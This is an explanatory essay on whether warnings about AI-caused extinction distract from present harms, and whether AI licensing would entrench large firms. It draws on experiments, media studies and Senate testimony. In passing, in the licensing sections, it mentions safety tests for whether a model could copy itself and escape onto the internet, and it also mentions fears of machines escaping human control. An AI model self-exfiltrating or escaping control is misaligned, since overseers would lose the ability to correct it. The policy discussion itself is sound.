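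Whittaker said in June 2023 that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulators needed to solve. She told the news site Context the same month that researchers such as Gebru and Buolamwini had been documenting actual harms for years and "piling up the receipts". She put her hopes in privacy laws, which would limit the data companies can collect, and in organised workers, such as the Hollywood writers who wanted limits on AI in their industry. Raji's complaint about science fiction that June was also about work that people could have started immediately.

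*Nature*'s editors added a motive for the warnings, which they compared to a magician's sleight of hand. They wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. The philosopher Huw Price quotes and attacks both passages in *Big bang, low bar* (2024).

In August, Bender and Alex Hanna, the research director of Gebru's institute DAIR, published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They write that corporate laboratories produce pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The closest they come to an example is a meeting that summer at which AI companies made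 voluntary promises to President Biden. They call the promises toothless and say the promises hinted at theoretical apocalypse instead of stressing real dangers. They have plenty of evidence for the harms but don't name a regulator who neglected one because of a warning about extinction.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, Burrell (2023), the research director of Data & Society, linked talk of extinction to an older habit among technologists. She cited a 2010 book in which Paul Dourish and Genevieve Bell described how technologists focus on a future "just around the corner" and so avoid responsibility for the present. In her view, a frightening future serves this purpose just as well as a rosy one, because nobody can disprove something that hasn't happened yet.

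Some executives made the complaint too. Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use of our time'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Gomez worried about armies of fake accounts on social media and about people taking medical advice from chatbots, and called the extinction debates "distractions". In November Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said that speculative predictions should not crowd out "proximate challenges". These remarks are hard to reconcile with *Nature*'s idea that such talk serves technology firms, because executives would have little reason to discourage it if it served all of them.

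### How one worry could displace another

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a July 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, gives the fullest account of how the distraction would happen. It was written by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, a group of three academics in Montreal and a vice president of Google. They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have only so many hours, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so attention tends to concentrate on the same issues. They conclude that making extinction a global priority would take time and money from issues such as workers' rights, privacy and biased decisions.

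They add that rules designed for a superintelligence may work badly for present problems. For example, a government afraid of runaway AI might restrict the open release of models and training data. That could make AI less transparent and help a few large firms keep a monopoly, even if talk of extinction drew no attention away from present harms.

Richards and colleagues think most of those raising the alarm are sincere, want some research on extinction to continue, and accept that the subject draws policymakers' attention to AI safety. But they argue that giving priority to existential risk may weaken efforts against known harms, while "the converse is not true".

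Limited resources mean that attention to extinction must displace something, but not necessarily present harms. A parliament that spends an afternoon on runaway AI may have cancelled a debate on facial recognition or one on fisheries. A scare about one danger of a technology can also make people curious about its other dangers. The asymmetry doesn't follow from limited attention either, since that should work in both directions. Richards and colleagues base it on a further belief, that solving present problems also closes off routes to extinction. Teaching people to resist today's AI scams, for instance, might make it harder for a future machine to manipulate them. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, two doctoral students working on AI safety, likewise argued that solving current problems could help to prevent extinction, but concluded that people should talk about both (*AI Poses Doomsday Risks*,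 in TIME that August).

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out premise by premise. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation;
- it leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks;
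- it leads politicians to propose laws about future AI.

A further premise says that these effects, if they exist, distract from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of this argument. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They argue that executives dominate many policy debates because they are rich and powerful, and that tobacco and energy executives did so while playing down risks. Against the claim that companies talk only about future risks, they cite Google, whose chief executive called historically inaccurate and biased pictures from its image generator unacceptable and took the feature offline. On laws, they point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic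 risk from the largest models.

Some of this evidence is thin. We can learn little from an apology for an embarrassing product about how a company talks to lawmakers the rest of the year. It would also be enough for the critics' case if executives who were already powerful found extinction a convenient subject, even if talking about it hadn't made them powerful. Swoboda and colleagues allow that there could be some distraction, for instance if people worried about extinction neglected to clean biased material out of training data because doing so wouldn't help against a rogue machine. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter and so has an interest in the answer.

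The argument that present harms deserve priority because they are more urgent is different from both the Noema essay's argument and this reconstruction. Lazar and colleagues argued for that priority without needing to show that the warnings had distracted anyone. Someone can hold that governments should deal with biased software first even if the warnings have drawn no attention away from its victims.

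### What would count as evidence

"Attention" covers several different things in this dispute, and a finding about one of them may not carry over to the rest. There are at least four versions of the distraction hypothesis, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

- Individuals worry less about present harms after hearing about extinction. An experiment can test this by showing the warnings to some people and not to others.
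- News organisations run fewer or less prominent stories about present harms when they cover extinction. A test needs counts of both kinds of story over time, with some estimate of what editors would otherwise have printed.
- Lawmakers and regulators give present harms less time. The evidence would be in hearings, bills, staffing and enforcement, before and after the warnings.
- Funders give less money to people working on present harms. Here one would need the grants, and ideally some knowledge of where the money for existential risk would otherwise have gone.

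Late in 2023 Erich Grunewald collected evidence on several of these in the Effective Altruism Forum post that gathered Raji's and similar remarks. He works in AI governance, but was writing for himself and not his employer, and he said he stood closer to the people worried about existential risk. He looked at policy, internet searches, Twitter followers, grants and a comparison with environmentalism. He thought each piece of evidence was weak on its own, but that together they gave some reason to think talk of extinction had not distracted from present harms so far.

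### What individuals worry about

The best evidence concerns individuals. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 participants, run between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

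Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across topics.

Participants then rated different outcomes. In Study 1 they rated how likely AI was to cause each one or be capable of causing it, which Hoes and Gilardi call capability. The researchers later suspected that this question mixed up a harm's probability with its severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they asked all three questions.

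The existential headlines worked on their own subject. They raised AI's perceived capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. On a ten-point scale in Study 3 the increase was 0.31, but that result was statistically weak. The distraction hypothesis predicts that the same headlines would lower the ratings for immediate harms. These are the changes they produced:

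| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Anyone who runs many tests will get some small p-values by luck, so Hoes and Gilardi, who had registered 69 hypotheses, adjusted theirs upwards.

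Only one of the seven changes is a fall. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought the impact of immediate harms would be 0.42 points smaller, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A critic would predict this, since a wrongful arrest may look minor compared with human extinction. But the fall did not recur in Study 3, which was larger and whose published figures are hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points.

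However, Study 3 differed from Study 2 in two ways, either of which might have affected the results. It had no British participants, and everyone in it rated every statement about each kind of outcome, whereas people in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. Hoes and Gilardi write in the body of the article that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a fairer summary than their unqualified title.

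Participants in every group of Study 3 also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They judged the two kinds of harm to be about equal in impact. So a year later, the warnings of 2023 had not persuaded these people that extinction was the more likely danger.

The experiments have limits that matter for the wider dispute. Participants saw five headlines once, while a newspaper reader in 2023 saw such stories for months. Rating scales also don't require a choice. A participant can rate both extinction and biased software highly, but reading an article about one leaves less time to read about the other. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings, which come closer to a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

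Grunewald's data on Google searches and Twitter followers are closer to real behaviour, though harder to interpret. He compared searches before, during and after the burst of extinction coverage in the spring of 2023. People searched for Bender, Buolamwini, Gebru, Raji and Whittaker, and for organisations such as the AI Now Institute, about as often as before or more often. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had been rising since the spring. On Twitter, critics of the warnings gained followers at least as fast as before, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender.

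General excitement about AI could have raised all these numbers, hiding a loss of attention to present harms. Grunewald accounted for this with a simple statistical model in which interest in AI drives both searches about existential risk and searches about the other topics. The model assumes that the remaining, unmeasured influences on each are independent of one another. Most of the estimated effects were too small to distinguish from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations and interest in copyright fell by 0.3.

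The fall is weak evidence for the critics because many searches for "copyright" have nothing to do with AI. Grunewald says that the model is not accurate and that other causes probably interfere. Bender's name is also an imperfect proxy for the harms she studies, since many people may have looked her up to read about her quarrel with those who feared extinction.

### What the news covers

The complaint about journalism, as The Nation put it, is that warnings about future dangers drown out stories of harm already under way. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, academic ethicists blame both the doomsayers and the reporters who invite them.

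News coverage of AI became more anxious after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after the release by looking for word patterns that suggest danger. The share of articles with at least one such pattern rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warning language became up to three times as common. References to unspecified "AI risks" also became more frequent. This increase can't show which kind of fear was growing, because a story about chatbots that invent facts and one about rogue machines might both mention AI risks.

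Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, count existential risks separately from other kinds. They collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and used a language model to identify the negative effects each one described. This produced 47,731 effects from 16,312 articles. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety and cognitive risks. Existential risks came fifth of six, ahead only of environmental ones.

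Existential risks ranked so low that coverage of extinction can't have driven present harms out of the news altogether, though it may have taken some of their space. Allaham and colleagues counted how often each risk appeared over almost three years, but did not test whether one kind of story fell when another rose. Their count gives a front-page interview with Hinton the same weight as a short item on an inside page, and it leaves out many articles that were behind paywalls.

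The same three researchers examined six countries more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Socioeconomic and environmental risks dominated again, but less so in India and Israel than in the other four. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about malicious people misusing AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks. An editor's politics may therefore affect which harms readers hear about, regardless of what AI companies say.

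The years after 2023 could provide a better test. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, suggests that public talk of extinction had faded by March 2026, although the argument over distraction revived that year. If stories about extinction had been crowding out stories about wrongful arrests, coverage of the arrests should have increased while there was less talk of extinction. Researchers would need to allow for the growth of AI, which gave journalists more present harms to report.

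### Lawmakers and regulators

Critics such as Hanna and Bender cared most about governments' attention, because laws can force companies to change more reliably than public concern can. Grunewald's main evidence that the warnings didn't divert that attention is President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023, which also covered such present harms as bias, fraud, loss of privacy and lost jobs. Buolamwini, who had said that same month that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention", called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, election interference and other present concerns.

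This is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that talk of extinction pushes everything else off the agenda, but it is weaker evidence against a milder version. Legislators can introduce a bill with little effort, and it may go nowhere. An executive order can include a paragraph on discrimination while the officials carrying it out spend most of their time on other things. Grunewald acknowledged some evidence for the other side. At Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to extinction.

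Newsom's decisions in California have the same limitation as evidence. After hearing many warnings about AI catastrophe, he still signed laws about deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks. But nobody knows what he would have signed if the legislature had spent those months on biased hiring software.

A proper test would track how an institution's staff spend their time. Suppose that a consumer agency has twenty people who understand AI, and its minister asks for a report on machines that escape human control. If eight of them write the report, and inspections of credit-scoring software fall by a third that year, the report has drawn attention from a present harm, even if the public worries about credit scoring as much as ever. If the minister instead hires eight new people to write it, and they later help with the inspections, concern about extinction has helped to address the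 harms that the critics care about. Neither surveys of the public nor lists of the subjects that a government mentions in its announcements can distinguish these cases.

The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but one that leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented. If so, a harm could lose its place on the agenda without anyone deciding it was unimportant.

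### Money

Organisations that work on present harms do not seem to have had more trouble raising money in 2023. Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two of their main American funders, and found that Gebru's DAIR, Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and AI for the People all received large ones that year. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say over what period.

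The timing limits how useful this evidence is. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and Grunewald could not rule out that MacArthur had made its awards before the spring's warnings. A change in donors' attitudes in May might not affect what grantees received until the following year.

Grants for research on present harms could also rise by less than they would have without competition from research on extinction. Whether that happens depends on where the competing money comes from. A longtermist donor who pays for research on runaway AI might otherwise have paid for research on pandemics, in which case DAIR loses nothing. But if a government research council has a fixed budget for AI, each project it funds on superintelligence leaves less for the study of biased medical software.

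Grunewald's last piece of evidence is a comparison with environmentalism. Defenders of the warnings like to say that environmentalists don't complain that climate change distracts people from overfishing, and that AI should be no different. But Grunewald thought that few environmentalists care only about near-term damage, and that those few do complain about climate change taking all the attention. He also thought somebody might reasonably ask whether air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, has lost attention to climate change. The share of deaths it causes has fallen over three decades, but it might have fallen faster without the competition. The comparison is weak evidence about AI in either direction.

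### How small a chance is worth attention

If the warnings did take some attention from present harms, whether that was a mistake would depend on how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Grunewald concluded that the debate about distraction was itself a distraction, and that the two sides should have been arguing about those questions all along.

Price had made a related point against *Nature* within weeks of its editorial. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. Neither was neutral, since Matthew Connelly directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and Price had been its academic director.

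Their main objection was that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A hospital emergency department, for instance, tests many healthy people with mild chest pain, because an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed heart attack. In 1986 engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals on the Challenger space shuttle's boosters fail. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. Price later proposed "big bang, low bar" as a slogan for the principle.

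Price uses commercial flying, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a rough guide to how small a risk should be taken seriously. He argues that a technology that could kill everyone should be at least that safe, so anyone who dismisses the danger needs to be extremely sure, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise for such certainty. The comparison is crude, as he admits, since airlines fly millions of times a year and learn from each accident.

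One could object that the principle would justify almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh its improbability. Richards and colleagues compare the fear of extinction to Pascal's wager, which holds that it is rational to believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is too much to risk. The loss in the wager is infinite, so no probability above zero is small enough to ignore. But Price's principle doesn't depend on an infinite loss, and when the loss is finite, a small enough probability can be ignored. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is, on average, as bad as the certain death of eight million, but at one in a trillion the average falls to less than a hundredth of one death.

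Price also replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5 per cent. Price's reply depends on how reliable such estimates are. He points out that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to go on either, though he grants that they had designed the part that worried them, while nobody has yet built the machine that Hinton and Bengio fear.

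Even if Price is right, his principle doesn't determine how a government should divide its budget. He objects to *Nature*'s call to stop talking about extinction, while Richards and colleagues object to making extinction a global priority. A government could meet both objections by paying a small team to watch for runaway AI and a much larger one to enforce the law against discriminatory software.

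## Whether rules against extreme risk protect large companies

Some critics thought the companies wanted to use the fear of extinction to get rules that only large firms could follow. In their account, a leading company warns that AI could cause a catastrophe and proposes licensing, so that nobody may build or release certain AI systems without a government permit. To get a permit, a developer would have to pay for tests, auditors and lawyers, which the leading company could afford but its small rivals couldn't. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, might not qualify at all, because nobody can control the copies. The leading company would then have fewer competitors and official certification that its AI is safe.

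The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes this line in arguing against special laws for new technologies. Stigler thought that firms with enough political influence would use the state to keep competitors out. He studied, for example, the weight limits that American states set for trucks, which railways wanted low because trucks were taking their freight. Dickinson also cites Mancur Olson's explanation of why voters put up with this. If a rule is worth $100 million a year to one company and costs each American 30 cents, the company will send lobbyists to Washington, but hardly anyone else will bother to oppose the rule.

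Whether a rule protects large companies depends largely on whether its cost grows with the size of the firm. If a licence costs every applicant $5 million a year, a firm with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05 per cent of its revenue on it, while a firm with $10 million spends 50 per cent. The large firm also loses money, but it may gladly pay if the rule removes a competitor that would have cost it more.

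There is some evidence that people at the large firms worried about such competitors. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI To Scare Up* reports that a memo leaked in May 2023 and attributed to a Google researcher warned that open-source AI "has been quietly eating our lunch". The memo suggests a motive, but it is one researcher's opinion and doesn't show that Google wanted licensing as a remedy.

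### Altman's testimony

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to license the most powerful AI models. Dick Durbin, chairman of the full Judiciary Committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024).

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make if they were in charge. Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety tests, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, with independent audits of the results. Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer such rules. Altman answered, "I love my current job," but offered to recommend other people. People who worry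 about regulatory capture could object that a company was offering to suggest its own regulators, though the senators may not have known many other people to ask.

Altman also told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not slow down small companies, independent researchers or open-source models. He said the easiest way to separate them from the leaders was by the amount of computing power that went into a model, but he would have preferred to draw the line at what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure "should be on us. It should be on Google", and on the few others in the lead. He warned against burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle but a smaller one couldn't. But he thought that small models could also do great harm and that their makers would still have to follow some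 rules.

Altman's proposal was therefore quite different from the flat $5 million fee. His critics could reply that it is easy to promise an exemption at a hearing, and that companies do their more detailed lobbying later, when officials write the rules. Around that time, OpenAI was lobbying in Brussels for lighter requirements under the European Union's AI Act.

Altman also relied less on extinction than one would expect from the capture argument. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman discussed jobs in his reply. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for criticising large language models, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear. Altman then said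 it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did, however, tell Senator Mazie Hirono that although the models of 2023 didn't require a licensing agency, much more powerful ones would.

In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman published the remark that Blumenthal later read out, so Altman can't have made up the fear to protect the company. He could still have found it useful once the company existed.

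Marcus testified beside him, as did Christina Montgomery of IBM. Marcus also supported licensing, and wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines. But he warned that a badly designed system would be like greenwashing, in that the government would look busy, nothing would change, and only the big companies could bear the burden. Montgomery opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, so the large companies at the hearing did not agree about licensing.

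Senator Josh Hawley thought that agencies usually end up controlled by the businesses they are supposed to regulate, and proposed letting people sue AI companies instead. Dickinson likewise trusts courts and general law more than new regulators. An industry may find it harder to capture hundreds of courts than one agency. But courts mostly award compensation after harm has occurred, which would be impossible if AI caused human extinction.

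### Who testified, and which ideas prevailed

The subcommittee held five more hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed all six hearings, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. She grouped passages by theme to find the ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up.

Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her own table shows a more mixed group. It lists eight of the 21 as wholly in the industry, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft. Three more, among them Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, combine industry with research, and another two had left the industry. Even if all thirteen are counted, the industry's share is 62 per cent, and that count includes Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed. No trade union sent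 a representative, however, while publishers and broadcasters sent three.

Leach found three ideas that prevailed at the hearings:

- AI will bring enormous benefits. Stuart Russell, who has spent years warning about AI, put the value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more.
- Nobody can stop it. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both said the genie was out of the bottle.
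- American companies advance American values. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company called DeepMedia AI, warned senators not to copy China's state-driven approach.

Leach thinks these beliefs made strict regulation look futile or even un-American, and left little room to consider the harm AI was already doing. She counts Altman's concern for small companies as part of the same rhetoric, because it appeals to the dream of an entrepreneur succeeding in a free market. If she is right, the industry influenced the senators mainly by shaping what they thought was possible. That would tend to produce weak rules, whereas critics of licensing feared strict ones.

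She supports each idea with representative quotations but doesn't count how often witnesses or senators challenged it, so readers can't easily tell how completely the ideas prevailed. She also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation to slow AI down or limit the companies' power. This is hard to reconcile with the first hearing, where Altman agreed that an agency should be able to put a company out of business and Blumenthal suggested banning some uses of AI.

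### The case against licensing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists, answered the proposal in June 2023 with *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They thought criminals would ignore the requirement. A government could make data centres report any customer who used a lot of computing power, but developers need less and less of it to reach a given level of performance. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing power needed to train an image-recognition program of the same quality fell by a factor of 44. Falcon, one of the best open-source language models of the time, took 384 chips and 60 days to train, which they estimated would cost less than $1 million. They argued that licensing might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few years, but that too many people could then afford it for anyone to police them.

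They also expected licensing to leave a handful of companies in charge, and thought this would create new dangers. If thousands of apps run on one model, a hacker who finds a flaw in it can attack them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, an applicant it rejects may not get an interview anywhere. The companies would decide what chatbots may talk about, and might influence the opinions of everyone who talks to them. Once licensed, they could also dismiss critics as outsiders who didn't understand the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the lobbying for licences could itself be seen as regulatory capture.

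Narayanan and Kapoor preferred to have many universities, companies and non-profit groups build and test advanced models. According to Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk*, their later book, *AI Snake Oil*, proposed protecting the things an attacker would need or target. For example, governments could control the laboratory supplies needed to make a virus, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. Jeremy Howard, who had written with Narayanan about the extinction statement, also attacked licensing that summer. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argued that strict licensing and surveillance would concentrate power so heavily that they might undo some of the social gains of the Enlightenment.

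Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody could enforce licensing and that it would keep competitors out. Both claims can be true despite the apparent conflict, because honest start-ups might obey the rule while criminals ignored it, and the public would then get the concentration without the safety. A more serious objection is that they give little weight to the few years that licensing might gain. Bengio thought human-level AI might be only five years away, and for someone who agrees with him, three extra years to prepare defences could justify a large loss of competition.

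### The quarrel of October 2023

On 29 October 2023, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was replying to Max Tegmark, whose institute had published the pause letter, and accused Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio of "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research. DailyAI, which reproduced the post, also quoted his fear that a few companies from the American West Coast and China would come to control everybody's "entire digital diet".

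The next day the Australian Financial Review published an interview in which Andrew Ng said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider also quoted his complaint that lobbyists were using this fear as a weapon. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023), he thought the idea of AI causing extinction and the idea of burdensome licensing were both bad, and that together they made a "massively, colossally dumb" policy. He said he supported thoughtful regulation.

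Hinton answered that Ng was alleging a big-tech conspiracy. As evidence against this, he said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of what LeCun had written and that Google DeepMind was not trying to capture its regulators. He thought it better to discuss how to control superintelligent machines before anyone built one.

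Hinton gives a good answer to the claim that large companies invented the fear, but his answer doesn't show that they won't profit from it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies a story from economics to AI. Baptists in the American South supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans because legal shops had to close. The bootleggers made money even though the Baptists were sincere. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, and Hinton could easily be one of them. The bootleggers' profits are also not evidence about whether alcohol is harmful.

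Meta, LeCun's employer, had a stake in the outcome too. In December it launched the AI Alliance with IBM to promote open development. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported that technology leaders on both sides were calling for regulation while lobbying hard for the new rules to favour them.

On 31 October, the day before Britain's AI Safety Summit opened, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. More than 70 people initially signed it, including LeCun and Ng. They conceded that bad actors could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones, and that public scrutiny generally made technology safer. They called the belief that only tight, proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They warned that hurrying into the wrong kind of regulation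 could concentrate power and hurt competition. Unlike Ng in his interview, they didn't accuse anybody of spreading fear for profit, so someone who took the risk of extinction seriously could agree with much of what they wrote. They didn't say what to do about a model too dangerous to publish.

### Who would bear the cost

The arithmetic of the $5 million licence changes if only firms with revenue above $500 million have to buy one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act later used the same revenue threshold.

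| Annual revenue | Share of revenue if every developer pays | Share if only firms above $500 million pay |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The start-up now pays nothing. The $600 million firm still spends about 17 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant does, but a cost below 1 per cent of revenue is unlikely to ruin it. According to Axios (2023), Microsoft also supported licensing but wanted to limit it to a small number of very advanced models, and said it did not want regulation of the many others already in use. Elon Musk, who by then also had an AI company, replied to Ng with a similar distinction, writing that the danger came from supercomputers costing billions of dollars and not from "some startup in a garage".

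A limit based on computing power or ability protects small developers less reliably than one based on revenue. Altman told Ossoff that the computing limit would have to change, and might come down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a limit based on what a model can do, which would come to apply to smaller developers even if regulators never changed it. If language models became cheaper to train at the rate Narayanan and Kapoor give for image recognition, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $2.3 million seven years later. A rule written with OpenAI and Google in mind would by then apply to start-ups. Regulators could exempt start-ups again, but they would have a good reason not to if the ability is dangerous.

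An exemption for small firms does not fully answer Ng and LeCun's objection either. Many start-ups build their products on open-weight models trained by larger companies. If a licensing agency forbids Meta to publish its next model, a firm with $10 million in revenue loses a free model it could have built on, even though it needs no licence itself.

Whether a rule protects large companies depends on the kind of rule as well as the threshold. The essay *AI Regulation* treats disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing as four separate proposals. A company that must disclose its safety tests has to write a report, but it can usually go ahead without approval. Under licensing, an official can refuse approval, and a large company that wants to keep rivals out needs officials to have that power.

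People often confused disclosure requirements with permit requirements. On the day Ng's interview appeared, President Biden signed his executive order on AI. Ala Shaabana, a co-founder of the open-AI group Opentensor Foundation, told TechNewsWorld that developers would have to report the training of a model and get government approval for it, and that only companies like Meta, OpenAI and Google could manage this. The order did require reports, but only about training runs larger than any publicly known at the time, and it didn't require approval. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require disclosure but not permits.

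Licensing also has problems unrelated to competition. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examined whether drug approval could be a model for regulating the most advanced AI, and found several mismatches. It is harder to say where an AI system begins and ends than a medicine, because people keep modifying the system. Regulators also face dangers whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. A drug company can give a pill to 3,000 volunteers and count how many have heart attacks, but it is much harder to design a trial that would show how likely a model is to escape human control.

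### Two complaints under one name

A rule can help large companies and still make people safer. Crash tests, for instance, cost a small carmaker more per car than a large one, but they save lives. Metcalf, in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture and describes in detail the injustices that captured rules could cause. But Metcalf defines capture as the use of regulation by powerful organisations to enrich themselves *unjustly*. On that definition, a critic would need to show both that OpenAI would gain from a licence and that the gain would be unfair, for example because a cheaper rule would reduce the danger just as much.

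Concentration might even be part of how licensing works. When Booker asked Altman about the small number of companies at the frontier, Altman saw danger in it but also a benefit, since regulators would have fewer companies to watch. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that with so few companies, a flaw in one company's model threatens everyone who uses it. Which consideration matters more depends on whether one is more worried about new companies being reckless or large ones being careless.

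Some support for licensing came from people with no AI product to protect. *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, a letter sent to leading members of Congress on 25 October 2023 by the youth group Encode Justice and Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, asked for policies against both present harms and emerging threats. The two groups could still have been helping the large companies without meaning to, as the Baptists helped the bootleggers.

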